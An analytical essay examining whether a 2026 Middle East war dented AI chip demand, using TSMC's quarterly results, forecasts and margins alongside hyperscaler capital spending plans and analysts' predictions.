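When Sunny Lin of UBS asked about consumer demand in April, Wei said TSMC had seen "a little bit softer market", which he blamed on higher memory prices affecting price-sensitive products, especially PCs and smartphones. High-end phones were doing better, which helped TSMC because they use its most advanced chips.

The memory problem began before the war. An article on the investing platform Longport about TSMC's January results explains that memory makers were giving priority to the high-bandwidth memory that goes into Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. That left phone and PC makers short of ordinary memory, and they had to raise their prices. The research firm IDC had already lowered its forecasts for 2026 shipments, and Macquarie Capital expected smartphone sales to fall 11.6% over the year. (TSMC's 11% fall in phone revenue is not a confirmation of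 that forecast, since it compares the first quarter with the previous one.)

Part of the weakness in phones was therefore a side effect of strong demand for AI. Seasonal phone demand and memory prices are enough to explain the 11% drop in phone revenue, though the war that broke out during the quarter may also have made consumers somewhat more cautious.

Memory prices also affect the HPC figure, because HPC includes PC processors. A softer PC market would have held back HPC growth, so the rest of the category may have grown by more than 20%.

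### Fuller factories

Gross margin was 66.2%, above the 63% to 65% TSMC forecast in January, partly because its factories were fuller than it expected. A chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so extra production raises the margin.

A change in demand can affect factory use before it affects revenue, because a wafer occupies machines from the day TSMC starts it. International accounting rules also require companies to expense the cost of unusually idle machines in the period when they are idle. If customers had told TSMC in March to start far fewer wafers, the first-quarter margin would probably have been lower, months before the cut reduced sales.

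This is modest evidence that new orders held up in March. A moderate cut in orders could still have gone unnoticed, because January and February make up most of the quarter and TSMC could have used any idle machines for other customers.

The margin forecast for the second quarter is more informative. TSMC expected 66.5% at the midpoint, mainly because it planned to use more of its factory capacity and reduce costs. Many of the wafers it would start between April and June would bring in revenue only in the third quarter or later. Customers could still have changed those orders after the war began, and TSMC evidently did not expect them to cut much.

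### Forecasts made during the war

By April 16, TSMC's managers had seen almost seven weeks of war and had spoken again to the cloud companies. They did not lower any of their main January forecasts.

| Forecast | January 15 | April 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the current quarter | US$34.6–35.8 billion | US$39.0–40.2 billion |
| Revenue growth in 2026, in US dollars | Close to 30% | Above 30% |
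| Capital expenditure in 2026 | US$52–56 billion | Toward the high end of that range |
| Yearly growth in accelerator revenue, 2024–2029 | Mid-to-high fifties percent | Toward the higher fifties |

These forecasts are better evidence of wartime demand than March revenue is, but some depend more than others on orders that customers could still change.

The second-quarter forecast was a larger surprise than the April 10 revenue figure. Its midpoint was US$39.6 billion, or NT$1,255 billion at TSMC's assumed exchange rate. Reuters had reported on April 10 that analysts expected about NT$1.2 trillion, so the forecast was roughly 5% higher. TSMC's second-quarter revenue later reached the top of the forecast range.

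Still, TSMC had to start the wafer for a packaged accelerator in about January, before the war, to sell it by June 30. The forecast shows that customers still intended to take chips already in production, but it is much weaker evidence about what they were ordering in April.

The full-year forecast covers more of those newer orders. To grow by 30%, TSMC needed about US$159 billion of revenue in 2026. First-quarter revenue and the midpoint of the second-quarter forecast totaled US$75.5 billion, which left about US$83 billion for the second half, or an average of nearly US$42 billion a quarter. That average was 5% more than TSMC expected in the second quarter, so its managers did not expect sales to fall later in the year.

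The April forecast still left room for slower growth. Second-half revenue of US$83 billion would be about a quarter more than in the second half of 2025, while first-half revenue was on course to grow by about 36%. However, "above 30%" has no upper limit, and Wei promised a more precise number in July. The forecast therefore shows that TSMC did not expect a slump, but it is compatible with some weakening of demand.

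The capital expenditure forecast has a different strength as evidence because TSMC had to spend its own money to meet it. The company had spent US$11.1 billion by the end of March, so around US$45 billion of the planned total remained. If managers had been worried about the war, they could have aimed for the middle of the range and spent US$2 billion less. Huang also expected spending over the next three years to be significantly higher than the US$101 billion of the past three.

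However, much of this money would pay for capacity that TSMC needed in 2027 or later. A company may keep building through a bad year if it believes in the longer trend, so the spending plan is good evidence that TSMC expected the war's effect to be small or temporary, but weaker evidence that the war had no effect.

None of the forecasts can separate the war's effect on demand, because demand was also rising for other reasons. Wei pointed to the shift from chatbots to AI agents, which process many more tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and so need more computing power. If agents had raised expected demand by 10% and the war had lowered it by 3%, TSMC would still have raised its forecasts. The higher forecasts therefore do not prove that the war "failed to dent" demand, although investors in AI chips may care mainly about the combined result.

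### How much weight to give Wei's caution

Wei also told investors that the situation in the Middle East "brings further macroeconomic uncertainties" and that TSMC was being "prudent in our business planning". He then called AI demand "extremely robust".

The word "prudent" is not much of a warning about the war, because Wei used it on every earnings call from January to October:

| Call | Reasons given for prudence |
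|---|---|
| January | Tariffs and rising component prices |
| April | Rising component prices and the Middle East |
| July | Rising component prices and macroeconomic uncertainty |
| October | Rising component prices and macroeconomic uncertainty |

The October wording comes from the Chinese transcript that 张 published. TSMC raised its full-year growth forecast on each of the last three calls, so its prudence evidently did not stop it from expecting faster growth. The mention of the Middle East was new in April. Wei presented it as a risk to the wider economy and did not say that any customer had reduced its orders.

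TSMC's managers had reasons to sound confident. They were asking shareholders to accept record spending, and admitting that AI customers were hesitating could have hurt the share price. They also relied on customers who had little reason to volunteer doubts, so they could have been sincere and still too optimistic.

They also had a reason to be careful with numbers, because investors can check a quarterly revenue forecast within three months and a miss in the middle of a war would have damaged TSMC's credibility. The forecast of US$39.0 billion to US$40.2 billion therefore deserves more weight than phrases such as "extremely robust", which nobody can test.

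The legal notice attached to the results is standard wording and adds little. In it, TSMC warned that actual results could differ from its forecasts if, among other things, a major customer failed to keep up its orders. The notice does not mention the war, and for further risks it refers readers to an annual report filed in April 2025, ten months before the first strike.

### How analysts and investors responded

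None of the eight analysts who asked questions on the April 16 call asked about the war. They asked how long the shortage would last, whether Intel could win packaging work from TSMC and how much TSMC would spend on new factories. Huang had already discussed energy, helium and chemicals in his prepared remarks, which may have answered some of their questions about the war. Even so, analysts who feared that the war would soon reduce AI orders would probably have asked about it.

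Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* (2026) treats the war as a matter of costs. The investment research firm expected higher raw material prices to affect TSMC's finances less than the start of 2-nanometer production and the expansion outside Taiwan. It assumed no serious disruption to supplies and kept its fair value estimate at NT$2,700 per share, because the results had barely changed its long-term view. The note mistakenly gives the previous quarter's gross margin, 62.3%, as the new one, but this does not affect its argument about the war.

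TSMC's shares fell after the results, even though earnings per share had beaten analysts' forecasts by 5.4% and the company had raised its outlook. AllInvestView's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q1 2026 Earnings Recap* (2026) puts the drop at 3.1% after one day and 2.4% after five.

High expectations are the most likely explanation for the one-day fall in TSMC's shares. MacroMicro reports that the shares had risen 6.6% in the week before the call and already reflected investors' optimism. Some investors may have sold once the good news arrived. If both sources refer to the same listing, the shares were still about 3% higher after the fall than a week before the call.

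Competition may also have contributed to the fall. Morningstar thought the shares were undervalued because investors worried too much that Intel would use its packaging technology to win customers from TSMC. That would explain a low valuation in general rather than one day's fall, but it fits the questions analysts asked on the call. The worry also concerns which company will make AI chips, and it would make little sense if investors expected demand for those chips to collapse.

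A one-day move of 3% is weak evidence about demand, since share prices also respond to interest rates, the wider market and news from the war. TSMC's shares were up 9.75% thirty days after the results, according to AllInvestView.

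## What chip buyers and TSMC's later results showed

The March warnings were about the hyperscalers' budgets, which measure AI demand more directly than TSMC's sales or share price. Cloud companies set their budgets before they order chips, so a wartime loss of confidence should have reduced their capital expenditure (capex) plans first. Before the war, S&P Global put the combined 2026 capex plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at about US$635 billion. If the warnings had been right, the companies would have lowered those plans when they reported results in late April or July.

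### The buyers' budgets

Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plan twice. Its February figure below comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026), its two later figures from S&P Global (2026), and Meta's figure from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

| Company | Date of the plan | Capex planned for 2026 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | February, before the war | 175–185 |
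| Alphabet | Before its July results | 180–190 |
| Alphabet | July | 195–205 |
| Meta | October | 135–145 |

The midpoint of Alphabet's spending plan rose 11%, from US$180 billion to US$200 billion. Three-quarters of that increase came in July, after fighting with Iran had resumed. Analysts had expected US$187.8 billion, according to Visible Alpha. Its head of research, Otto, had warned in March of possible cuts. Alphabet also told investors it expected to spend even more in 2027.

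The largest surprise came before the war, when Alphabet's February plan exceeded analysts' forecasts of about US$115 billion by some US$65 billion. The wartime increases added less than a third as much.

Alphabet's order for chips may have grown much less than its budget, because higher prices can use up part of an increase. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and on TSMC's July call Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley described memory as a big chunk of AI capex. Alphabet planned to spend about 60% of its budget on servers. If, for illustration, the servers in its February plan had become 10% more expensive, the same machines would have cost about US$11 billion more, over half of the US$20 billion increase in its budget.

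Even so, Alphabet had more demand for computing than it could serve. S&P Global reports that the company was therefore renting capacity from other cloud providers, which cost more than using its own. A company that expected the war to reduce demand would have had little reason to accept lower profit margins for extra capacity.

Meta raised its capex range more modestly in October, lifting only the low end, to US$135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026). So late in the year, that mostly means Meta had ruled out spending less. Its actual spending is more informative. Third-quarter capex was nearly double the previous year's, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

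Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend about US$340 billion, roughly half of what the four companies had planned before the war. Their budgets don't rule out a cut at Amazon or Microsoft. Wei said in July that the cloud companies, as a group, were still giving TSMC a "very strong signal and positive outlook". A large cut at either company would be hard to reconcile with that statement, but a small one would be consistent with it.

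### Whether the buyers could still afford it

In April, Epoch AI argued that the hyperscalers' immense cash flows protected them from higher interest rates. That protection weakened during the year. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, was 74.1% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and Meta's was minus US$2.12 billion in the third.

Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter operating income fell 37%, because costs rose 68% to US$51.6 billion while revenue rose 26% to US$64.6 billion. Gerut attributes the decline to AI spending and billions of dollars in legal settlements, neither of which has much to do with the war.

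Higher interest rates alone would not have stopped Meta from spending as planned. If it had borrowed the whole US$2.12 billion shortfall, an extra percentage point of interest would have cost about US$21 million a year, which is trivial for a company with its revenue. Its shareholders' patience was probably a tighter limit, because they could see spending growing much faster than sales, but Meta kept its plan.

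Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to US$40.58 billion, so the business that pays for data centers was still growing quickly. Its net income fell 24% because it lost US$8.66 billion on its shareholdings, after gaining US$10.73 billion on them a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Alphabet also had US$1.08 trillion of future spending commitments by the end of September, some of them running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate. Commitments are harder to abandon than budgets, so they make a sudden collapse in spending less likely. But they are a poor guide to how the company views the war, because it signed some of them before the war began and can't easily abandon them.

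The remaining financial worry was that Gulf investors might pull back. Epoch AI had estimated that Middle Eastern investors spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Alphabet's two spending increases alone came to US$20 billion, so one hyperscaler could make up for a good part of any withdrawal.

AI developers had seemed more exposed than the hyperscalers to a loss of Gulf money, but Anthropic found other funding. It raised about US$81 billion when it went public on November 19, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some Gulf funds may have bought shares, but an offering of that size does not suggest the war had left AI companies short of capital.

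### The war after April 10

The truce that began on April 8 ended when fighting resumed on July 8. On November 10, talks were under way, but there was apparently still no settled ceasefire. *台積電10月營收年增近6成 基本面強 哲哲看好AI後市* (蘇, 2026) reports that Donald Trump had called new American attacks on Iran very unlikely as long as the talks kept moving. Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, had fallen nearly 6% overnight.

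The Taiwanese analyst 郭哲榮 (Kuo Che-jung), whom 蘇 quotes, took the lower oil price as a sign that a ceasefire was coming. He argued that peace would make interest rate rises much less likely and so reduce borrowing costs for AI companies. The worry in March had been that war would raise those costs through higher interest rates. Kuo's argument implies that this was still a concern in November, eight months into the war, and that AI companies had kept growing despite it.

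The later quarters are a better test of a long energy disruption than of long fighting. The fighting stopped for three months, but much of the world's helium was still cut off in November, so companies had months to react to disrupted supplies. They had less time to react to the second round of fighting, and TSMC's sales take even longer to respond.

The table applies TSMC's production times to each quarter's sales. A 5-nanometer wafer takes about three months, and a packaged chip takes ten more weeks.

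| Quarter of sale | Finished wafers started after February 28 | Packaged chips started after February 28 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | None | None |
| April–June | Those sold from early June | None |
| July–September | All | Those sold from mid-August |
| October–December | All | All |

By the third quarter, TSMC was mostly selling chips that customers could have cancelled before production began. This removes much of the doubt that production times cast on the March figure. Some doubt remains because Nvidia's lead time is nine months, so an order it placed in the first week of the war would have become a finished product only around the end of November.

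TSMC's third-quarter sales provide almost no evidence about the effect of the renewed fighting. If a customer had reacted on July 8 by telling TSMC to start fewer wafers, sales would not have begun to fall until early October for finished wafers and mid-December for packaged chips. Budgets and forecasts are therefore better evidence for that quarter than sales.

### TSMC's second and third quarters

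TSMC's revenue grew in every quarter of the war. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) gives the second- and third-quarter totals in New Taiwan dollars, and *台積電法說》全年營收成長上修至44%！AI需求、2奈米擴產與毛利率展望 8要點一次看* (黃, 2026) gives the fourth-quarter forecast.

| 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (NT$ billion) | 1,134 | 1,270 | 1,494 | 1,663–1,727 |
| Change from a year earlier, in NT$ | +35% | +36% | +51% | +59% to +65% |
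| Revenue (US$ billion) | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 52.3–54.3 |
| Change from a year earlier, in US$ | +41% | about +34% | +41% | +58% at the midpoint |
| HPC share of revenue | 61% | 66% | 68% | |

TSMC's revenue in US dollars rose 12% from the first quarter to the second, almost twice the previous quarter's increase. Year-over-year growth still slowed, because revenue had risen even faster between the same two quarters of 2025.

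HPC accounted for about nine-tenths of TSMC's revenue growth between the first and third quarters, though not all of that growth came from AI. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by the HPC share gives about NT$692 billion in the first quarter and NT$1,016 billion in the third, an increase of 47%. Revenue from everything else rose by about NT$36 billion, or 8%.

AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call, wrongly reports a 12% fall in "Data Center Equipment", which a reader could mistake for a sign of weak AI demand. The figure is for DCE, TSMC's abbreviation for digital consumer electronics, which makes up 1% of its revenue.

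TSMC's third-quarter growth seems to have come mostly from new capacity. Its 2-nanometer chips rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8% in the third. If wafer revenue grew as fast as total revenue, 2-nanometer chips accounted for more than a third of the increase and 3-nanometer chips for half. Revenue from the 5-nanometer family was flat, even though AI chips use it. This doesn't necessarily mean demand weakened, because TSMC was converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips.

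TSMC had planned the 2-nanometer expansion long before the war. Wei said in July that it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production. Customers still had to want the chips in 2026, but how fast sales grew depended heavily on decisions made around 2021.

TSMC's average wait for payment changed little, from 26 days in the first quarter to 29 in the second and 28 in the third. A small rise is normal when sales grow within a quarter, because customers have not yet paid for the most recent deliveries. If the war had left many of TSMC's customers short of cash, the average would probably have risen more.

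When TSMC announced its preliminary third-quarter revenue on October 8, Business Standard's *TSMC Q3 revenue surges 50% to $46.71 billion, beats market forecast* (2026) attributed the record to surging demand for AI applications. Bloomberg and Reuters had inferred much the same on April 10. The inference was better supported in October because TSMC had started making most of the chips behind the third-quarter revenue during the war, and had already published two quarterly breakdowns showing that HPC was driving its growth.

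### Three increases in the annual forecast

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue on each of its three earnings calls after the war began. The table converts the forecast growth rates into dollars, starting from 2025 revenue of US$122 billion.

| Date | Revenue growth in 2026, in US$ | Implied revenue (US$ billion) | Planned capex (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Close to 30% | About 159 | 52–56 |
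| April 16 | Above 30% | More than 159 | High end of 52–56 |
| July 16 | Slightly above 40% | More than 171 | 60–64 |
| October 15 | About 44% | About 176 | 60–64 |

The October forecast agrees with TSMC's quarterly figures. Revenue for the first three quarters and the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast add up to US$176.1 billion.

Most of the improvement came in the second half of the year. The minimum growth in TSMC's April forecast, 30%, required only about US$83 billion of revenue between July and December, which left room for growth to slow sharply. Growth sped up instead, and by October TSMC had sold US$46.7 billion in the third quarter and expected about US$53.3 billion in the fourth. The total of about US$100 billion was a fifth more than the April minimum.

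Two of the three increases came after fighting resumed. The October 15 forecast is the better evidence because TSMC's managers had by then known about the renewed war for more than three months, compared with only eight days on July 16. Sales so far support the October forecast. EconoTimes reported on November 10 that October revenue was NT$586.89 billion, which is about 4% above the monthly average implied by the midpoint of the fourth-quarter forecast.

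TSMC did not raise its capex plan again in October. It had spent US$40.6 billion by the end of September, so it needed to spend at least US$19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the US$60 billion lower end of its range. That would be almost 25% more than in any earlier quarter of the year. AlphaSense reports that chipmaking machines were in short supply and rising in price. Late deliveries could therefore push some spending into 2027 even if TSMC remained confident in demand, and some of the larger budget would pay for higher prices rather than more machines.

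In July, Wei also announced another US$100 billion of investment in Arizona, bringing the total there to US$265 billion. The announcement shows confidence, but it is weaker evidence than the 2026 budget because the new investment has no firm timetable. When analysts asked for one, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and customer demand, so TSMC could slow the project if AI spending fell.

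Wei expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but added, "Whether in between there's a dip or not, I'm not very sure." In October, TSMC was still planning carefully for 2027 because of economic uncertainty and the effect of memory prices on consumer products.

### Why the war could still have reduced demand

TSMC was still short of capacity in October, and 黃 reports that CoWoS packaging remained tight. As in March, a moderate fall in AI demand could therefore have left TSMC's revenue unchanged.

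Sales of chips that were not in short supply are a partial check on the war's effect, because no long queue of orders would have hidden a fall in demand. If the war had badly damaged the world economy, sales of car and phone chips should have suffered. TSMC's automotive revenue instead rose 15% in the second quarter and 23% in the third. Its smartphone revenue fell 4% in the second quarter and rose 10% in the third, though new phones usually lift third-quarter sales.

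These figures weigh against a deep slump in demand for ordinary chips, but they come from small or seasonal markets. Cars account for only 4% of TSMC's revenue, and carmakers may have been restocking. Wei also said on both calls that consumer markets were struggling, though memory prices had begun rising before the war.

AI demand was growing for reasons unrelated to the war. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to US$30.71 billion in the third quarter, which Xinhua attributes to strong business demand for AI infrastructure and services. Google Cloud's operating income roughly tripled, to US$11.12 billion. Its customers were therefore using its data centers and paying enough to make them profitable. This eases some of the concern that chip buyers might be accepting chips they did not need, as phone companies had in 2022.

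Rising cloud revenue is incomplete evidence of AI demand, because some of the money behind that demand comes from the companies that supply the chips. On the July call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research pointed out that TSMC's direct customers were financing and investing in AI demand. A chip designer that invests in a cloud company or AI developer can help it keep buying chips through a difficult period. Wei replied that TSMC itself did not make such arrangements.

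Fontanelli also thought that TSMC depended more than ever on its five largest customers. Wei was not worried and said that many new companies were entering the AI industry. But with so few large buyers, TSMC's results reflect a handful of companies' plans more than how AI customers in general responded to the war.

Nobody can observe how large AI demand would have been without the war. If TSMC's revenue would have grown 50% in 2026 in peacetime, growth of 44% would mean the war cost it about US$7 billion in revenue, even though the company raised its forecast three times. TSMC may not have had the capacity to grow 50%, in which case some of the lost demand would only have shortened the queue for its chips. The published results are compatible with a loss of that kind or with no loss.

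In July, the International Monetary Fund concluded that AI-driven demand had offset part of the oil shock. If the IMF was right, technology companies' spending was supporting the economy, which partly reverses Otto's argument that the economy threatened that spending. The economy's resilience would then be partly a result of AI demand, and so would not be independent evidence that the war was harmless.

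### The March warnings and the outcome

Otto had warned that persistently high oil prices could lead the hyperscalers to revise their plans in the first and second quarters. By July, Alphabet had revised its plan twice, both times upward. Her warning was conditional, and a longer or more expensive oil shock might still have proved her right. But the disruption lasted well beyond the two quarters she named, and Alphabet and Meta were spending more at the end of that period than at the beginning.

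Olson had expected expensive energy to hurt the hyperscalers more than AI developers. Alphabet's results did not fit that prediction well, because its cloud business became more profitable as customers used more AI. Meta's results fit better, because its costs rose much faster than its revenue, but its legal settlements and its decision to build more are enough to explain much of that. The analysts Reuters cited in April had warned of data center delays. TSMC was checking for delays itself, and in October its assessment of construction and power supply in the United States was positive "so far", according to AlphaSense.

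UBS and Epoch AI made more accurate predictions. UBS had predicted that AI spending would stay insulated from the conflict unless it became protracted. By November most people would probably have called the conflict protracted, but spending had still grown, so UBS was if anything too cautious. Epoch AI had expected the hyperscalers' own spending to matter far more than Gulf money or electricity prices. The budgets support that view, although shrinking free cash flow left Alphabet and Meta less room to absorb a second shock than in February.
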